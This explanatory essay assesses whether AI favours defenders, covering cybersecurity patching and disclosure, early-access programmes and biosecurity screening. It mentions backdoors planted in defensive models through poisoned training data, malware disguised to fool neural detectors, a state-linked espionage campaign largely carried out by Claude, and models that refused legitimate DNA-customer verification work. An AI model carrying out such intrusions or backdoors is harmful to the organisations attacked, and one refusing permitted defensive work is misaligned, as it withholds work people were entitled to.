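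*Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the concern that if AI speeds up AI research, offensive capabilities may arrive sooner while human institutions work no faster than before. In the hospital's case, a lead of five months instead of nine would triple the period of exposure, from two months to six, even if the hospital worked as fast as before.

Buterin took a version of this objection seriously in *d/acc* (2025), a follow-up to his essay. Critics in the AI safety community told him that his approach would be fine with half a century to prepare, but that superintelligence might be only about six years away. In that case, they argued, society would have to slow down the dangerous technology as well as speed up the defences. He proposed two kinds of measure in response. The first is liability for harm, including for the owners of equipment that an AI system takes over, which would give them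 a reason to secure it. The second, if liability proved too weak, is the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips might need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running.

The second measure is a considerable concession because it is capability-modifying and requires the kind of central control that d/acc tries to avoid, although dividing the power among three bodies would limit that control. This suggests that defensive acceleration works best alongside some way of gaining time.

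*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that defence alone can be enough when access to powerful AI is wide, because defences would have to work in every area where an attacker could cause a catastrophe. If there were five such areas and defence had an independent 90% chance of succeeding in each, it would succeed in all five only 59% of the time. This is a good argument against relying on defence alone, but each successful defence would still remove a danger. The paper also accepts that defensive acceleration may avoid some risks.

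### The case against defensive AI

A developer can describe almost any advance as defensive. Bostrom's 2002 passage, for example, listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, partly because it might shorten the dangerous period between destructive nanotechnology and the defences against it. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as an example of the principle, and adds that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. An AI company could use similar reasoning to justify training ever stronger models while spending little on getting defences installed.

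In some cases, defenders may need stronger models if attackers are going to have them, but this doesn't justify every new model. One useful check is whether the benefit requires a new capability or only wider use of an existing one. For example, a town hospital that has never run last year's tool on its network doesn't need a newer one. A company that says a model is for defence should be able to name the organisations that will use it, the flaws or attacks it will address, and when it expects the work to be done.

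Dependence on the defending AI is a more practical problem. A security system needs deep access to the machines it protects, so its failures do more damage than most software failures, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. Using AI for defence adds new ways for the system to fail. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues point out that attackers can disguise malicious software so that a neural network fails to detect it. Someone who tampers with the training data can also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. If thousands of organisations build their defences on one model, a single backdoor could leave all of them vulnerable to attack.

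Ordinary precautions reduce this risk. An organisation can keep a fallback that does not depend on the AI. It can also let the AI isolate a suspicious computer for an hour, which is easy to reverse, but require a person's approval before the AI deletes files or shuts down a hospital ward's network. Approval takes time, though, and a fast attack may be over before anyone responds. The AI's authority should therefore depend on how much harm a false alarm would do compared with an hour's delay.

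Supporters of defensive technology disagree about surveillance. Bostrom listed it as a way to reduce risk because it makes rules easier to enforce. If small groups can do enormous damage, watching for them may look like the only defence left. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. Buterin fears that AI removes an old limit on tyranny, the need for many people to watch everybody else. In *My techno-optimism*, he imagines a ruling group of 500 people, or even five, keeping control of a whole country.

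Buterin's answer is to prefer defences that work without identifying anyone. Air filters protect everyone in a room without identifying who is ill, and a secure computer resists thieves whoever they are. Cryptography can also let people prove one fact about themselves, such as their citizenship, without revealing who they are. These methods should come first where they work well enough. They are less convincing against a lone attacker when attack is much easier than defence, because a government may have to find the attacker beforehand. In such cases, tight limits on who may search the data, and for what purpose, matter more than the AI's accuracy.

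The broadest complaint is that defensive AI offers technical fixes for political problems. Nielsen notes that the approach assumes the cure for technology is more technology, which gives more power to the people who build it. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on international relations research to argue that technologies have no fixed offence-defence balance. Their effects depend on strategy and geopolitics, and peace comes more from statecraft than from invention. Anti-missile defences, for instance, can be very destabilising. The essay makes a partial exception for AI and biotechnology, where it finds some defensive acceleration very promising if done carefully.

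Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues concede that technical solutions have limits and that policy will be essential. Their Cold War example partly supports the critics. Better forecasts might have helped leaders, but Washington and Moscow also reduced the danger by setting up a direct line and agreeing to limit their weapons. An AI system that flags hostile messages within minutes would not repair the distrust of government that made those messages effective in RAND's games.

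A hospital can patch its computers without waiting for a treaty. The technical and political approaches compete mainly for money and attention, and they help with different problems. A water company can fix its own software and a foreign minister can negotiate with another country's intelligence service, but neither can do the other's job.

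## Does AI help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity?

AI has made it much easier for both defenders and attackers to find flaws in software. But defenders must also write patches and get organisations to install them, and AI has sped up those steps much less. In the short run, this probably helps attackers against organisations that install patches slowly, such as hospitals with old equipment, though defenders have a good chance of benefiting more than attackers in the long run.

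### From discovery to installation

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). In 2026 the security firm Calif used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP. Another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. The two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in.

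A flaw like this goes through five steps:

1. Discovery: somebody notices code that may be unsafe.
2. Confirmation: an expert reproduces the problem, checks whether anyone has already reported it and judges how serious it is.
3. Patch writing: a programmer changes the code and tests that the change removes the flaw without breaking anything else.
4. Release: the software's maintainers, the people who look after its code, publish a corrected version.
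5. Installation: every organisation that uses the software tests the new version and installs it.

PHP is open-source software, so anyone can read and reuse its code. The foundation behind it has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. They had known about the problem for two years but had not thought it urgent. After the new reports, maintainers and security companies spent about two months preparing a response in private, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*.

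They worked in private because publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. Researchers usually wait 90 days after discovery to publish the details, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. This time, either the secret got out or somebody else found the flaws. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded attempts to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the foundation released its patches on 21 October, and that Amazon does not know how the attackers learned of them. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that mass activity began soon after the release.

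Keeping software flaws secret may protect users less as AI improves. The software researcher Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack (InfoQ, *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026). If he is right, maintainers have to release patches sooner and users have to install them faster.

| Step | What AI has changed | What still takes time |
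|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Searches millions of lines of code in days | Little |
| Confirmation | Removes many duplicates and weak findings | Experts check what remains |
| Patch writing | Drafts a patch in minutes | Many drafts fail or break something else |
| Release | Little | Small teams, often of volunteers, review every change |
| Installation | Very little | Organisations test updates, schedule downtime and replace old versions |

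### What defenders have found with AI

The best-controlled test is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by the US military research agency DARPA that ended in August 2025. The teams' systems had to find and fix flaws in real software without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest. In the final, seven systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws.

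DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semi-final a year earlier. The teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per task.

Because the organisers planted the flaws, they could count how many the systems missed, which nobody can do with ordinary software. But planted flaws may be easier to find than the ones programmers make by accident, and the totals combine seven systems, so individual systems may have done much worse. The $152 figure also excludes maintainers' and users' work. The systems did find 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams found 83 more in a follow-up that ended in March 2026, as Cybersecurity Dive reports.

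Google says that its AI agent, Big Sleep, stopped an attack before it happened. The company had intelligence about a flaw known only to attackers in SQLite, a widely used database program, and Big Sleep found it. Google's *A summer of security* calls this probably the first time an AI agent had directly foiled such an attempt. However, Google would not explain how the attack was stopped, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how close the attack was, or whether people with the same information would have found the flaw.

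Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The company said the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. Within weeks, about 50 partners had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. The comparison was not controlled, and some of the increase may have come from Mozilla searching harder the second time.

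OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, includes Patch the Planet, which pairs AI with engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits to help open-source projects. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the engineers built one testing system with the AI's help in less than a day and estimated that it would normally have taken at least several weeks. They still check every finding themselves because the models produce many false alarms.

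Public agencies have also had some success. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the European Union's cyber agencies reviewed 27 software projects with help from AI, and that maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. Poland's national response team used AI to help find six flaws in one manufacturer's network equipment, and confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks the team had already observed. This is stronger evidence of a benefit than a count of flaws, because attackers were already targeting the equipment.

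### Why patches lag behind reports

Anthropic (2026) has a public dashboard that tracks what happens to the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 2 November, the models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had patched 629.

The table compares this with the position in May, as recorded in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). It also shows Patch the Planet's results from OpenAI's *Daybreak* and Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026).

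| Programme and date | Findings | Patched or patch accepted | Share | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 22 May | 1,596 reported | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| Anthropic, 2 November | 5,087 reported | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |
| Patch the Planet, August | 858 | 143 | 17% | 715 |
| Patch the Planet, 25 October | 1,995 | 466 | 23% | 1,529 |

The share of findings with a patch has risen in both programmes, but the number without a patch has also risen. Anthropic's backlog roughly tripled in just over five months.

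The backlog overstates the danger somewhat, partly because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an outside check, so some are probably false alarms. The 94% also includes duplicates of known flaws and real flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix because attackers can rarely reach them. The models overestimate severity too. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical and agreed with the rating for only 62%.

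Even so, people are the main bottleneck in fixing flaws. Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. It also says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but this figure probably covers only flaws that already have a patch, which may be the easier ones to fix.

The maintainers of OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receive as many as 70. Only about one in ten of the vulnerability reports in the past year led to a published flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Ruling out a flaw can take longer than confirming one. The team behind curl, a program for transferring data, stopped taking security reports in July 2026 to let its members rest. Google stopped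 accepting reports to its open-source reward programme in October after a rise in invalid ones, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

A pilot by GitHub and Microsoft suggests a better way to report flaws. Their AI system flagged 9,791 possible flaws in six projects. The companies removed duplicates, sorted the findings automatically and had specialists check them, then sent maintainers 99 reports, each with a suggested fix. The maintainers had fixed 55 (56%) by 15 November, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*. That share is far above those in the table, though six projects in a pilot may not be typical. Wolf and Cochran (2026) state the lesson in their title, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.

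However, the fixes have to work. The podcast episode *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) discusses a study Hoodlet co-wrote on the success rate of AI-written patches. The results look better with human review. In a review of its own work, Trail of Bits examined more than 130 changes that projects had accepted and found 21 new faults, such as a function that no longer worked, but none that weakened security.

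Organisations that control their own code can patch it much faster than open-source projects can. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes this speed to companies mostly fixing their own software, while open-source patches usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

### Patches that nobody installs

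Once maintainers release a patch, someone has to install it on every affected machine. IBM and Red Hat cite research in which serious flaws in applications took an average of about 55 days to fix, while half of the flaws in third-party components were still there after 358 days. Kumari (2026), in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, also reports the companies' estimate that fixing a hypothetical flaw in one common Java component across 285,000 applications would take 5.7 million hours of engineering work, or 20 hours per application.

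The data on PHP2Shell are unusually good because the security company Censys scans the internet and records which version of PHP each server reports. On 26 October, five days after the patches came out, about 11 million services ran a safe version and 32.4 million ran a vulnerable one. By 30 October, the number of vulnerable services had fallen to 29.6 million, according to Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026).

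Most of the vulnerable services ran versions that the PHP developers no longer support. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* reports that about 24 million ran PHP 8.1 or older, for which there was no ready-made update. The developers published corrected source code for three of the old versions, but administrators had to build it into their software themselves. Where the patch was easy to install, most people installed it quickly. About 11 million of the 20 million services on supported versions (56%) were safe after five days.

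These figures are rough. More than half of all PHP services hide their version, and Censys counts some safe servers as vulnerable because some suppliers fix the flaw without changing the version number. But the general pattern is clear enough, and finding flaws faster does not protect a server whose owner has ignored updates for years.

AI also increases the number of patches to install. Microsoft's monthly release in September 2026 fixed about 964 flaws (FOSS Force, *Fresh Eyes on Old Code*, 2026). Microsoft bundles these fixes, so companies don't have to install each one separately, but a bigger bundle has more ways to break something and may need more testing.

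### Proving that a flaw cannot exist

Formal verification could avoid some of this work. An engineer writes down a property that a program should have and proves mathematically that it holds for every permitted input, whereas ordinary tests try only some inputs. A computer checks each step of the proof. The method used to be too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

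In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude sometimes had to patch flaws before it could complete a proof. A computer checks the proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them.

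However, a proof covers only the property that it proves. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That rules out a common kind of flaw, but not mistakes in the program's logic. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. A proof about memory errors would probably not have ruled out this flaw, because the fault was in how the library checked certificates.

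Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI could make verification cheap enough that security would no longer depend on patching flaws before attackers exploit them. Galois sells verification services, but the argument is reasonable for new software and widely shared components. Verification helps much less with old software, because the verified version still has to replace the one in use.

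### How attackers use AI

Criminals and government-linked groups already use AI in attacks, according to AI companies' security analyses cited by Bengio and colleagues. The best-known case is a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed two months later. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to target about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made a few key decisions.

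The campaign showed that AI could replace much of the labour in an attack, although Claude was not always reliable and sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Anthropic noticed the campaign, and could investigate it and close the attackers' accounts, because they used its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have been monitoring them. Public cases may therefore be a poor guide to how common such attacks are.

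PHP2Shell has so far caused less damage than one might expect from the number of exposed servers. Entrevue reports that hackers with links to China took full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the wider situation in late October. One reason for the limited damage is that an attacker has to adapt each break-in to the exact software on the server, which AI could make easier. Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed.

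### Which side's advantages does AI strengthen?

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours defenders and nine that it favours attackers. His *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* concludes that AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, so there is no single answer to whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

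It can be true both that attackers need only one success and that they must get through every defence. A single flaw may be enough to get past one layer, but the attacker still has to get past the others. For example, the hackers who took over the 25 servers combined PHP2Shell with a separate flaw in Linux, the operating system that many servers run. AI makes it easier to find each flaw in such a chain, so defenders gain by adding layers that do not depend on flawless software.

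Attackers gain most from AI where mistakes do them little harm. An attacker can usually try again if half of its AI-written attempts fail, but a hospital may have to cancel operations if half of its patches fail. Lohn lists more bureaucracy and the need for reliability among defenders' disadvantages. AI reduces neither by much, and it also weakens one of defenders' advantages, which is that attacks take time. A senior IBM executive quoted by TechRadar said attackers had needed as little as 29 minutes to exploit a flaw.

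Defenders keep several advantages. They design their networks and can monitor everything on them, whereas an intruder has to work out the layout without being noticed. Defenders can also use AI openly, so identity checks for access to AI tools deter few genuine hospitals but many criminals.

Defenders sometimes know which code an attacker will search for flaws before the search begins. Google's security firm Mandiant used AI agents while investigating the theft of a company's code, which the thieves could search for flaws. The agents found more than 100 verified serious flaws in two days, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. The victim had a good chance of fixing them before the thieves could exploit them because it owned the code and could change it.

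Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers depends on the defender. A browser maker with its own engineers and automatic updates can benefit from almost every advance in AI, while a town's water company with ten-year-old software and one technician faces faster attackers and has more patches to install.

### How long does early access help?

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because neither it nor any other company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It hoped that defenders would fix the most important software before attackers had a similar model. In June 2026, it expected many other AI companies to have such a model within 6 to 12 months (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

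OpenAI launched a specialised security model in August, four months after Project Glasswing began. It limits access through two tiers of Daybreak. Blue gives approved defenders its general models with fewer restrictions, while Red gives them models trained for authorised attacks and other advanced research. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company checks users' identities, monitors their activity and requires individual users to log in with a physical security key.

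Access controls do not help once an open-weight model can do the same work. In early 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. If the same is true for hacking, attackers could download a model comparable to Mythos Preview by about April 2027.

Whether that is long enough depends on how fast organisations install patches. Suppose that defenders find a flaw on the first day of their lead and a patch is ready at once. If the remaining installations get fixed at a steady rate, then:

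Share still vulnerable = 0.5^(length of lead ÷ half-life)

| Defenders' lead | Still vulnerable with a half-life of 358 days | Still vulnerable with a half-life of 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 70% | 25% |
| 9 months | 59% | 12% |
| 12 months | 49% | 6% |

With the longer half-life, doubling the lead from six to 12 months reduces the share of machines still vulnerable only from 70% to 49%. Cutting the half-life to 90 days reduces it to 25% with the lead still at six months. These figures are optimistic, because patches are rarely ready on the first day and some machines never get one. They suggest that governments and AI companies would get more from early access if they also paid for patches to be installed.

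Early access also goes mostly to organisations that are already strong. Project Glasswing started with large technology companies and a bank, and its expansion in June added about 150 organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way does the most good per organisation, because a repair to a shared product also protects its customers. But a town hospital will not qualify, and it benefits only if it uses the repaired products and installs the updates. Anthropic accepts that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will probably need access to the most advanced tools.

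OpenAI has promised subsidised access worth $1 billion over six months for essential services and organisations with few resources. This could help, but it does not give a hospital a technician, a replacement for an old scanner or a night when it can shut down its network. Some security researchers also complain that Daybreak Blue is so restrictive that it leaves them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). In OpenAI's own test, its August specialist model carried out 95% of advanced security requests, compared with 2% for the general model under Blue. That gap matters more to a specialist who tests whether an attack would work than to a small utility, which mostly needs to install known patches.

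### Protection that does not need AI

Some of the most useful precautions against cyberattacks are old. Anthropic recommends standard controls from the American and British authorities because those controls protect an organisation even if a patch arrives late. Multi-factor authentication, network segmentation and offline backups each limit a different part of an attack.

Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, stops a criminal who has stolen only a password. In one case, a criminal broke into the email account of a bank's customer and made fake phone calls to support a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The bank stopped the transfer with help from Mythos Preview, but multi-factor authentication might have kept the criminal out of the email account. Multi-factor authentication would not stop PHP2Shell, which works without a login.

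**Network segmentation** limits how far an intruder can go. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 computers on a single network, and malicious software that infects one can reach them all. If the hospital divides them into ten segments of 100, and the software has a 10% chance of crossing into each of the other nine, it infects on average:

100 + (9 × 10% × 100) = 190 computers

The benefit of network segmentation disappears if every segment accepts the same administrator password, because an intruder who steals it can enter them all. Segmentation is especially useful for machines that nobody can patch, such as an old medical scanner whose maker has gone out of business. A hospital can limit that scanner to communicating with the computer that stores its images.

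**Offline backups** let a hospital rebuild its files without paying a ransom, except for anything recorded since the last copy. A hospital that makes a copy every night can lose up to a day of records, so staff need paper notes to fill the gap. They should also practise restoring the whole system, since a backup that takes three weeks to restore is of limited use to an emergency department. Backups don't stop criminals from threatening to publish stolen records.

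For a small organisation, these three measures should usually come before an AI system that searches for new flaws. They take staff time and cause some inconvenience, but they work against many attacks, with or without AI. An organisation that cannot update a vulnerable server can take it off the internet until a replacement is ready, as some website owners did after the PHP flaws became public.

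### The next few years and the longer run

For the next few years, the main danger is the delay between finding a flaw and installing its patch. Anthropic warns of new risks while people find flaws faster than they patch them. The growing backlog and the attacks on PHP before its patch came out both support this. So far, the evidence mostly shows how many systems are exposed. There is much less evidence on how many attacks have succeeded because of AI, and little on whether defensive AI has reduced the number of successful attacks.

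One case suggests that AI can help defenders fix flaws before attackers exploit them. OpenAI's model found a flaw in Firefox, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers win prizes for breaking into software. OpenAI says this led five of the six Firefox entries to withdraw, and nobody broke into the browser. The withdrawals suggest that several teams had independently found the same flaw. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling model, repairs help most when this happens.

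The longer-term case for defenders depends on catching flaws before they spread. OpenAI's researchers found five exploitable flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs website code. Google removed three of them within days of programmers introducing them, which left attackers little time to use them. If developers checked every change in this way before release, and proved the most important parts correct, there could be fewer new flaws.

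The cost also looks manageable for important software. In November 2026 OpenAI prepared patches for 948 possible flaws in the core of Linux for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. Finding flaws will become cheaper for attackers too, but they have to keep finding new ones, whereas a patch continues to protect everyone who has installed it.

Many organisations will be slow to reach that safer position. IT-Administrator reports that about 1.6 million PHP services still run a version released in 2019, and the developers provided no fix for it.

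## Can AI strengthen defences against biological threats?

AI can help at every stage of defence against a biological attack or a natural epidemic, but it speeds up computer work much more than physical work. For example, protecting a million nurses requires factories to make a million respirators, whereas a software company can copy a patch to a million machines in a day.

The main worry about AI and biology is that AI makes expert knowledge easier to get. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. AI systems now outperform virologists with PhDs on questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Doing the laboratory work is harder than answering questions about it, because it still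 takes materials, equipment and practice. Defences that target this physical work, or the outbreak itself, can therefore work even against someone with a very capable model.

### Screening DNA orders

Scientists who need a piece of DNA can send its sequence to a company that makes it, or print it on a benchtop machine in their laboratory. Nearly all of this work is harmless, and much of it goes into vaccines and diagnostic tests. Screening gives suppliers a chance to stop a dangerous order before they ship it.

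Suppliers check both the order and the customer. Software compares the order with known sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, staff check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the material. The software works well on known threats. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* describes a blinded test by NIST, the US standards agency, in which every tool detected more than 95% of the sequences of concern.

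AI protein design tools raised the question of whether DNA suppliers' screening software would recognise a dangerous protein that AI had redesigned. A team led by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, investigated this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The researchers used open-source AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins on a computer, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. They ran the corresponding DNA sequences through the suppliers' screening tools and separately estimated which variants were more likely to work like the originals.

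Some of the tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. The researchers then worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test and patch the software. After the patches, the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that were more likely to work, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

The team borrowed its approach to secrecy from cybersecurity. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the team worked confidentially with partners for 10 months and published only once suppliers had widely adopted the fixes. Some experts it consulted wanted full publication so that other researchers could build on the work, while others wanted to hold more back. As a compromise, the team sorted its data and code into tiers by how dangerous they might be. Researchers who want access apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity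 nonprofit, where a committee reviews who they are and what they plan to do. This makes the results harder for outsiders to check, but that seems justified to avoid publishing a guide to the weakness.

The patched tools still miss a small fraction of the variants, and some may do worse than the 97% average. The study used computer models to estimate which variants would work, so it does not show how many were dangerous. A follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, gave four patched tools a harder test. Two did well without further changes and the other two improved after upgrades, but the researchers still called for new methods.

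A more fundamental problem is that the software looks for sequences that resemble known threats, and AI may design harmful proteins that resemble nothing in the database. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues for moving towards screening by function, which means predicting what a sequence would do. AI will probably be essential for this, but its predictions are only as reliable as the laboratory evidence behind them.

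### Checking who is buying

Customer checks are a separate safeguard, because a supplier can refuse a suspicious buyer even if the software misclassifies the sequence. But they are much more expensive. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that checking the customer costs £73 per flagged order, compared with £0.53 for checking the sequence.

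One study tested whether AI could do the routine research involved in screening customers, such as confirming that a customer works at a certain university and has published related work. On 41 customer profiles, the best of five models reached the right conclusion 90.2% of the time and two human experts 89.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI-assisted check cost $1.18 per customer, including a person's time to review the findings, compared with $14.04 for the manual check. An independent test would be more convincing, because the human experts were co-authors and one builds screening software for a living.

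The researchers had to exclude several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, because they often refused the task on biosecurity grounds. Safeguards against misuse can therefore hinder defensive work, and developers may need to make exceptions for vetted suppliers. AI also cannot speed up customers' replies to requests for documents. Acelas and colleagues would leave the decision to ship to a person.

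### Screening rules in 2026

Suppliers that screen carefully lose some orders to those that don't. Gammack makes this argument for binding rules in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, on behalf of his own DNA company and others like it. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. Such a law would cost AI companies very little, since DNA suppliers would bear the burden, but that isn't a reason to reject it.

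On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that takes full effect in October 2027. From then, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and use screening software that NIST has checked. New benchtop machines must not run any job that the software has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

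Independent testing is better than suppliers vouching for themselves, but the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, and two bills that could close this gap are still before Congress. NIST also may not get the funding it needs for its new duties. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports a further concern, raised by Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these machines back but doesn't require them to.

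Other countries have mostly done less. Britain has voluntary screening guidance. The European Union is considering a law with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027 (*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026). China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. It has no national screening policy, although its largest suppliers say they screen.

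American buyers account for 30–40% of purchases, but Mehta and Hopkins think a law covering the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide, because foreign companies would have to comply to sell there. The November policy will reach fewer orders, since it covers only buyers with federal money.

The funder Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even if the industry meets both targets, some dangerous orders could get through, so a country also needs defences that work after a release.

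### Finding an outbreak early

Infected people shed genetic material from a virus into wastewater, often before they see a doctor. A laboratory can test wastewater for one known virus, or sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything unexpected. The second method, called pathogen-agnostic surveillance, is more useful against an engineered virus because nobody has to know in advance what to look for.

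AI can help pick out an unfamiliar sequence from the millions of ordinary ones in a sample, or detect that several clinics have recorded the same odd symptoms in one week. It can also improve tests for biological agents. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* explains that designed proteins can capture an agent from a sample and concentrate it, making it easier to detect.

But analysis is only one step. Suppose a city tests its sewage once a week, so the average delay before a new virus is sampled is three and a half days. Transport takes a day and a half, sequencing two days and analysis one day, and officials need four days to confirm the result and act. The response therefore comes after 12 days. If infections double every four days, 100 infections will have become 800 by then.

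If AI cuts the analysis time from a day to almost nothing, the figure falls to about 670. Sampling every day instead would shorten the average wait by three days and lower the figure to about 480. So the city would gain more from extra samples than from faster software, although AI might make daily sampling affordable by reducing the work per sample.

False alarms also limit what AI can do here. If a country tests 500 sites a day and the software wrongly raises an alarm on one sample in 1,000, officials will face a false alarm every two days on average. Requiring a repeat test or a matching signal from nearby clinics would remove most of these but add to the delay.

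### Respirators and clean air

Protective equipment and clean air can help before scientists have identified the virus that is spreading or made a vaccine against it. A well-fitted respirator filters out many kinds of airborne particles, and better ventilation or air filters reduce the amount of virus that people in a room breathe in.

AI adds least at this layer of defence. It might help engineers design better filters or decide which hospital rooms need them most, but workers still have to install the filters building by building. Suppose a country has 10 million essential workers and its factories can make 500,000 reusable respirators a month. Equipping everyone would take 20 months, and AI can do little to shorten that during an emergency. If the country already had eight million respirators in storage, it could make the rest in four months.

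Reusable respirators make it easier to keep workers supplied. If 10 million workers each used one disposable respirator per shift for 20 shifts a month, they would need 200 million a month, whereas 10 million reusable ones could last for many months with replacement filters.

### Vaccines and treatments

AI can probably help most with designing treatments. Researchers have already designed proteins that bind to influenza viruses and the virus that causes Covid-19, and such proteins could become treatments. AI could also help find broad-spectrum antivirals, drugs that work against many viruses, which doctors could use against a new virus before anyone had fully studied it.

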